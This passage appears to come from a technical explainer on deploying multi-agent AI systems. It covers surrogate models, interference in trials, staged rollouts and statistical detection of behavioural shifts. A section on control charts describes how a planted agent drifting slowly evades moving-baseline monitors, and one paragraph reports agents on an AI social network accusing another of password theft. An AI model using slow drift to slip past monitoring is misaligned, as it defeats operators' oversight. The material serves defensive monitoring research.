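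Below this turning point, simulating more agents makes the surrogate more accurate. Well above it, the error stays close to $|b|$.

The drivers leave the highway with probability $f(g)=g^2$ and misread a congestion of 0.5 as 0.3 or 0.7. This gives $f'=1$, $f''=2$ and $\tau^2=0.04$, so the turning point is 25 drivers.

The limits of about 29 households for the decision whether to work and about 25,000 for spending are turning points of this kind, calculated from the fitted formulas. The figure of 29 is only a rough estimate, because Itkin got about 140 when reading the same limit off simulations. The spending limit has not been tested directly, because the simulations in that experiment stopped at 3,200 households.

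Groups of agents can misread the signal in the same way, as drivers with the same traffic app do. If the developer knows which agents share a signal, a surrogate with a separate average for each group can remove the resulting error. The design of a platform can therefore determine whether a small trial predicts a large deployment. In a simulated social network, Itkin's error practically vanished as the network grew when everyone saw the same ranking of popular posts, but not when each interest group had a separate feed.

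Small prediction errors can also build up over time, so extrapolation is riskiest where feedback amplifies them. If each step adds an error of 0.1 percentage points and the system halves existing errors at every step, the total never exceeds 0.2 points. If it instead amplifies them by 10% per step, the total can reach about 16 points after 30 steps.

#### How far to trust the surrogate

This work comes from one independent researcher, Itkin, and relies mostly on one model, though Itkin repeated the test of shared and private signals with 13 sets of decisions from five companies' models. The main predictions held for 12 of the sets. Itkin recorded the predictions in advance but saved them to the repository together with the results, so outsiders can't confirm which came first.

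The surrogate also copies what the LLM did under one prompt. In EconAgent, the correlation between unemployment and inflation was −0.43 when DeepSeek answered directly and −0.73 when it reasoned first. A developer who changed the agents' prompt would have to collect new decisions from the LLM.

Some outcomes depend on facts that questioning a single agent can't reveal, however many questions are asked. Itkin fitted surrogate formulas to LLM traders' decisions, but the simulated market produced realistic extreme price swings only when Itkin assumed that trades move prices strongly. In a simulated town of 25 agents, a party invitation reached about 7 or about 19 of them, depending on how many acquaintances each was assumed to have. Itkin checks the surrogates against other simulations, so even a perfect match would not show that the surrogates or those simulations resemble a real deployment.

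### Interference in a limited release

The usual way to test a new product on real users is to give it to a random sample and compare them with everyone else. This measures the effect of a full release only if one user's result does not depend on who else has the product. Statisticians call such dependence interference.

Suppose every customer's agent asks three random sellers for offers and accepts the first offer it receives, much as the agents in Magentic Marketplace tended to do. A new sales agent answers faster than the old one, and sellers with the same kind of agent are equally likely to answer first.

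| Sellers with the new agent | Their chance of a sale per request | Chance for the other sellers | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33% | – |
| 10% | 90% | 27% | 63 points |
| 50% | 58% | 8% | 50 points |
| All | 33% | – | – |

A trial that gives 10% of sellers the new agent shows a gain of 63 percentage points for them, but releasing it to all sellers would produce no gain. The sellers in the trial take their extra sales from sellers without the agent, and after a full release there are no such sellers. The trial correctly measures one seller's advantage, but that advantage doesn't predict the change in total sales.

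Interference can also hide a benefit. A scheduling agent that saves time only when the other party has one too would look useless in a small trial.

Holtz, Lobel and colleagues measured the bias on Airbnb in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*. They ran two experiments side by side on the effect of a higher platform fee, one that randomly assigned the fee to individual listings and one that randomly assigned it to whole clusters of similar listings. At least 19.76% of the effect estimated from individual listings was due to interference. Guests who avoided a listing with the higher fee could book a similar one without it, which made the fee look more harmful than it would be if it applied to every listing. The true bias may be larger, because guests can also switch between clusters.

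#### Randomizing by cluster

In the example with the fast sales agent, a developer could choose whole cities at random and give the agent to every seller in them. If customers buy only in their own city, each seller has a 33% chance of a sale in cities with and without the agent, so the trial correctly shows no gain.

Randomizing by city makes the results less precise, because sellers in the same city share its weather, holidays and economy. Suppose there are 20 cities with 500 sellers each, and the correlation between two sellers in the same city is 0.05. Each city then counts as about 19 sellers under the formula for the effective number of independent agents, so the 10,000 sellers provide as much information as about 385 independent ones. Larger clusters reduce interference further but leave fewer units to compare.

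#### Randomizing by time period

A developer with only one city can run a switchback experiment, which switches all the sellers between the old and the new agent on randomly chosen days. This prevents the two agents from competing on the same day. But the effects of one day can carry over to the next, for example if customers who stocked up on Monday buy less on Tuesday. Longer periods reduce this problem but leave fewer periods to compare, since a 90-day trial has only about six two-week periods.

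Neither design captures effects that cross every boundary or take longer than the trial to appear. For example, a trial with a few cars would not have produced Waymo's backlog, and rival sellers might need months to change their prices in response to a new agent.

### Staged release

In a staged release, developers give a system to more and more users and can stop if something goes wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes a first stage limited, at the US government's request, to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI restricted use of GPT-6 Astra even internally before making it more widely available within the company. Outside OpenAI, selected organizations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users were due to follow within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026).

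Stages like these can show how a model behaves with real users, though trusted partners may not be typical. They show much less about how copies of the model behave with one another. If 1% of the agents in a market run the new model and agents meet at random, only one encounter in 10,000 is between two copies. At 10% it is one in 100, and at 50% one in four. Problems that arise when copies meet, such as price-fixing, may stay rare until the release is nearly complete. When stages are only days apart, competitors and customers also have little time to adapt between them.

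A developer could find such problems earlier by releasing the system to everyone in one warehouse, company or local market before moving on to the next. This would apply the idea of cluster randomization to the release. Copies of the system would interact often from the start, and the developer could still withdraw them from that one place.

All this assumes that somebody controls the rollout. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government by the research organization Gradient Institute, distinguishes three levels of control. Under singular governance, one organization governs every agent in the system. Under federated governance, several organizations deploy agents in a shared environment with agreed rules, and none can control the whole system alone. In open environments, agents use public infrastructure and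 no central authority governs them.

One organization can run a cluster trial on its own agents and undo a release. Several organizations would have to agree in advance on who gets the new system, what data they share and who can stop the trial. In an open environment, a developer can release its own system in stages but can't hold the other agents constant or recall them.

Even a small test can reach an open environment. One of the agents in Shapira and colleagues' study posted about its experiences on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. An agent from outside the lab then put the study's agent on a list of "arrests" for stealing a password. The researchers could shut down their own six agents, but they couldn't shut down the outside agent.

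## Detecting a shift after release

Once a system is in use, its operator can measure deployment conditions instead of predicting them. But the measurements arrive a few at a time and vary by chance. A partner that gives way nine times out of ten will sometimes fail to twice in a row, even though its behavior hasn't changed, so the operator needs a rule for deciding when the evidence is strong enough to act on.

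### What an operator can monitor

Inputs, such as camera images or users' prompts, are available immediately, but they can change harmlessly or stay the same while the partners change. On the narrow road, an approaching car looks the same whichever side its driver prefers. A record of which way oncoming cars steer would reveal the change, because co-players' actions are a direct sample of $\mu'$. Outcomes, such as blocked encounters or refunds, are closest to what the operator cares about, but the labels that would reveal a mistake usually arrive late or not at all, as Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) point out in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*.

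LLM agents have more parts that can change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the model, its document retrieval system, its tools, user feedback and the refusal policy. An operator with many agents also needs to measure the whole group, such as by counting how many agents send a request at the same moment.

### Comparing old data with new data

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of observations could plausibly have come from the same distribution. One version uses a kernel, a function $k$ that measures how similar two observations are. If $x$ and $x'$ are old observations and $y$ and $y'$ are new ones, the distance between the distributions is

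$$\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y),$$

which is zero if nothing has changed. Suppose a delivery robot often meets a partner at a doorway. The partner yields 90% of the time in training and 60% of the time after a shift. Let $k$ be 1 if two actions match and 0 otherwise. Two old actions match with probability 0.82, two new ones with probability 0.52, and an old and a new one with probability 0.58, so the distance is 0.18. To see whether chance could produce a distance this large, the operator shuffles the labels "old" and "new" many times and recalculates it.

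Another version trains a classifier to tell old observations from new ones. If the classifier beats guessing on observations it did not train on, the distributions differ. At the doorway, the best rule is to guess "old" when the partner yields and "new" when it doesn't, which is right 65% of the time if half the observations are old and half are new. With 100 test observations, the accuracy of guessing has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so 65% would be good evidence of a shift. A classifier is convenient for complicated inputs such as images, where a useful measure of similarity is hard to write down.

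*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used a kernel test to check whether companies offering Meta's Llama models serve the versions that Meta released. The kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. With about ten answers per prompt, the test's median chance of detecting alterations such as compressed weights or watermarks was 77.4%. It flagged 11 of 31 commercial services as differing from Meta's versions.

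Bridgeford and Helm (2025), in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested a group of 99 LLM agents. Each agent played a member of the US Congress and could look up that person's tweets. The researchers asked the agents the same questions at 14 points between 2018 and 2024 and measured how far each agent's answers had moved. Answers about public health changed most in the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic, while answers about candy showed no such pattern.

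In simulations, the test for single agents wrongly flagged 5% to 10% of unchanged agents. At that rate, an operator with 99 unchanged agents would expect about 5 to 10 false alarms per comparison. A separate test for the whole group had a false-alarm rate near the intended 5%. Neither test can identify which part of an agent changed.

### Testing continuously

An operator who repeats an ordinary test every hour will eventually get a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured this for tests that detect changes in a judge, a model that grades another system's outputs. The usual industry test, repeated at every observation without correction, raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from another. A sequential test, which allows for repeated checking, raised false alarms on about 3% and still detected between 83% and 100% of real changes.

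#### The cumulative sum

The best-known sequential test is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954. Each observation adds the logarithm of how much more likely it is after the shift than before. At the doorway, a partner that yields adds $\ln(0.6/0.9)=-0.41$, and one that doesn't adds $\ln(0.4/0.1)=1.39$. The sum never falls below zero:

$$W_n=\max(0,\;W_{n-1}+\ell_n),$$

where $\ell_n$ is the amount that observation $n$ adds. Before the shift, the average addition is $0.9\times(-0.41)+0.1\times1.39=-0.23$, so the sum stays near zero. After the shift it is $0.6\times(-0.41)+0.4\times1.39=0.31$, and the sum climbs. It reaches a threshold of 5 in roughly 16 observations.

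A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and a longer delay:

| Threshold | Observations from shift to alarm | Guaranteed average between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 20 observations |
| 5 | 16 | 148 observations |
| 10 | 32 | 22,000 observations |

The guaranteed average number of observations between false alarms is $e$ to the power of the threshold, but the actual number is higher. In this example, a threshold of 5 gives more than 1,000. An operator who monitors 1,000 partners separately would still see a false alarm in most rounds of observations. A threshold of 10 reduces this to at most one false alarm every 22 rounds on average and only doubles the delay.

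*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) explains why no other method can detect a shift much faster than CUSUM. If false alarms must be rare, the shortest possible delay is the evidence needed divided by the average evidence per observation, and CUSUM comes close to it. Small shifts therefore take a long time to detect. If the partner's rate of yielding fell only to 85%, each observation would add about 0.012 on average, and even a CUSUM designed for that shift would need about 400 observations to reach 5.

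This result assumes that the operator knows how the partner will behave after the shift. If the partner's rate falls to 80% and the operator uses the sum designed for 60%, the average addition is −0.05, so the alarm may take a very long time to sound. Such a mismatch may be why CUSUM does badly in some practical comparisons. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested eight detectors on a single simulated lander with faults such as a stuck actuator. It measured how often a detector gave a higher score to a moment after the fault than to one before it. The figure was 49.5% for CUSUM, no better than guessing, and 87.4% for a detector that learns to predict the next state.

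#### Conformal tests

A CUSUM that runs long enough will eventually raise a false alarm. Conformal test martingales limit the chance that this ever happens, and they do not require a guess about behavior after the shift. They work like a gambler betting that something has changed:

1. Give each new observation a score, such as how unusual a partner's action is.
2. Find the score's rank among the scores in a reference set from before release, as a fraction $p$ between 0 and 1. If nothing has changed, all ranks are about equally likely.
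3. Start with a wealth of 1 and multiply it by $1+\eta(p-\tfrac12)$ after each observation. The bet $\eta$ is positive if the gambler expects high ranks and negative for low ones.
4. Raise an alarm if the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$.

Without a shift, no bet makes money on average, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$ (Ville's inequality). An alarm set to sound at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever sounding falsely. If $\eta=1$ and every new score ranked at 0.8, the wealth would grow by 30% per observation and pass 100 after 18 observations.

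If new observations are added to the reference set, data from after the shift gradually come to look normal. A fixed set avoids this, but because it is only a sample, a gambler could profit from its errors even if nothing had changed. Liu and colleagues therefore use a version of the method that taxes every bet by enough to cover those errors.

Because of the tax, a gambler who bets during a long quiet period loses money and must win it back after the shift, which delays detection. The researchers therefore divide the initial wealth among many gamblers, who each start betting at a different time. When a shift came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations, this method detected it two to five times faster than earlier methods. The guarantee assumes that observations are independent, but successive actions by one partner usually depend on each other.

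Detection rates also depend on the system. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), one setting of such a test detected every shift for classifiers built on encoders, which only read text, but 57% to 77% of shifts for classifiers built on decoders, which can also generate text.

### Changes that single-agent logs miss

Suppose ten agents share a server that can handle five requests at once, and each agent sends a request 10% of the time. If they act independently, more than five requests arrive together about once in 7,000 moments. If they all send requests at the same moments, the server is overloaded 10% of the time. Each agent's log shows the same 10% request rate in both cases, so monitoring each agent separately would not detect the difference, however sensitive the monitors are.

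The change shows up in the number of simultaneous requests. The average stays at 1, but the standard deviation rises from 0.95 to 3, and the share of moments with no requests rises from 35% to 90%. A CUSUM on this number reaches 5 at the first burst of ten requests or after six moments in a row with no requests, whichever comes first. A real change would usually be less extreme. *Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024) treats the general problem of detecting a change in correlation.

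This works only if the logs share a clock and record individual requests. Daily totals from each agent would hide the bursts. If the ten agents belong to ten companies, perhaps only the server's owner has the data to detect them.

Other group measures suit other tasks. *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (2011) measures how long a team takes to agree again when its members switch plans. *Generalising Multi-Agent Cooperation through Task-Agnostic Communication* (2024) trains a network to compress and reconstruct what all the agents observe. When the network was trained with one to three agents, its reconstruction error rose well above the normal range with four or five, so the error could be used to detect a change in $N$.

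### Changed opponents and teammates

An agent can also monitor its partners and respond during a task. It usually does this by predicting a co-player's next action and checking how wrong the prediction was. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) keeps a running average of this error to detect when an opponent has switched strategies.

Another approach is to keep a list of known teammate types and update the probability of each. But *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) warns that an agent may be slow to recognize a change to a type it had almost ruled out. After 50 typical encounters with the partner at the doorway, an agent that started with even odds would put the odds of the 60% type at about 1 in 80,000. If the partner then changed, the agent would need about 36 more encounters to get back to even odds. CUSUM avoids this delay because its sum can't fall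 below zero.

Naik, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation*, compared detectors on two simulated robot arms that share a workspace. One arm could start by helping the other and then begin to block it. The detectors caught between 30% and 86% of switches within three steps (150 milliseconds), depending on the method. Naik and colleagues report that every method detected every switch within five steps, but this is hard to reconcile with their figures for one method, which needed six or more steps in a quarter of cases. They do not report false alarm rates.

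Collisions after a switch fell from 2.34 per episode without detection to 1.11 on average with it. But this benefit did not appear in a second experiment with longer episodes:

| Method | Switches detected | Collisions after the switch | Steps at close range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detection | 0% | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| UA-ToM (their own method) | 97.5% | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| LIAM (an earlier method) | 97.3% | 3.4 | 13.4 |
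| Told the moment of the switch | 100% | 2.6 | 5.3 |

Even perfect detection did not help here, so an operator needs to test the response to an alarm as well as the alarm itself. People also change less predictably than these scripted partners, which had only four types of behavior, all included in the detectors' training.

Tests on language models have given weaker results. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a CUSUM detector caught 6 of 18 drifting dialogues with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A looser rule caught 11 with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but it also raised false alarms in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 dialogues without drift. These were older models in single conversations, so the rates may not apply to teams of current agents.

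#### Groups that keep learning

A control chart raises an alarm when a measurement is too many standard deviations from its baseline, the average of past measurements. A fixed baseline causes false alarms if agents are supposed to learn. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five LLM agents that asked each other questions, some with answers that changed over time. A chart with a fixed baseline raised repeated alarms as the agents learned the new answers. These false alarms mostly disappeared when the baseline covered only the last 200 steps.

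But a moving baseline also adapts to harmful changes. Helm and colleagues made one agent give a planted response to a growing share of questions, up to 75%. The chart detected the change when it took 10 steps, but when it took 800, the measurements stayed mostly within the limits, even though the other agents' accuracy ended up lower. The same would happen at the doorway if the partner's rate of yielding fell from 90% to 60% over 300 days, because each day's rate would be only about 1.5 points below the average for the previous month.

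Helm and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can always move such a system some distance undetected by acting slowly enough. They conjecture that no monitor can both ignore all legitimate learning and detect every attacker. This conjecture may be too pessimistic for an operator with other information. For example, the operator could keep a fixed baseline for questions whose correct answers never change, because legitimate learning should not make an agent worse at them.

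### Harmless alarms and the operator's own updates

A statistically certain shift can be harmless or even helpful. If the partner at the doorway starts yielding 99% of the time, a two-sample test will eventually detect the change, but nobody needs to act. Similarly, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that running the same model on different software can change its outputs enough to trigger the kernel test.

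If harmful shifts are rare, most alarms will be false or caused by harmless shifts. Suppose one day in 100 brings a harmful shift, and a monitor raises an alarm on 90% of those days and 5% of the others. In 1,000 days it raises about 9 alarms on days with a harmful shift and 50 on other days, so only about 15% of its alarms come on days with a harmful shift. When a fast monitor of inputs or actions raises an alarm, an operator can then check outcomes, which are slower to measure but show whether the shift does harm.

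A shift may also come from an update to the agents themselves. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 commercial language model endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Thirty-four affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be more stable because anyone can download their weights. If many agents in a market use the same provider, one unannounced update can change all of them within an hour. A company that monitors only its own agents might then blame the shift on its customers or competitors.

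*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, 2026) proposes blocking each update until it passes tests for the risks of its application. A company can also keep some agents on the old version for comparison. If only the updated agents change, the update is the likely cause. But the old agents interact with the updated ones, so their results may change too, a problem known as interference.

### Responses to an alarm

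An agent can carry on, fall back on a cautious policy, adapt or hand over to a person. The best choice depends on the probability of a shift and the value of each response. On the narrow road, keeping right succeeds 95% of the time in normal traffic and 30% of the time after the shift, while keeping left succeeds 5% and 70% of the time. Suppose the agent can also pull over and wait, which always works but counts as only 0.6 of a success because of the delay. If $q$ is the probability that traffic has shifted, the expected value of keeping right is $0.95-0.65q$ and that of keeping left is $0.05+0.65q$. The agent does best by keeping right if $q$ is below 54%, waiting if it is between 54% and 85%, and keeping left if it is above 85%.

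An alarm that matters only 15% of the time would therefore not justify even waiting. If a block could injure someone, caution would be worthwhile at a much lower probability, because a mistake would do much more harm. Adapting is also risky because a co-player that knows how the agent responds could fake a change to make it switch.

Handing over to a person works only if that person is available and pays attention. If many alarms turn out to be harmless, people may start approving whatever the agent proposes. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, list approval fatigue and excessive trust in automation among the weaknesses of systems that rely on human approval. They recommend stricter safeguards where failures could cause irreversible harm, as in healthcare, than for tasks such as scheduling.

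In a large fleet, the agents' responses to alarms can themselves cause a shift. Agents with the same monitor tend to raise alarms together, and if they all ask for help at once, they create a backlog like Waymo's. If they all stop instead, they may block the road for each other and for everyone else. An operator can test this in simulation by triggering the alarm in every agent at once. The operator may find that only some of the cars in an area should stop while the others continue slowly.
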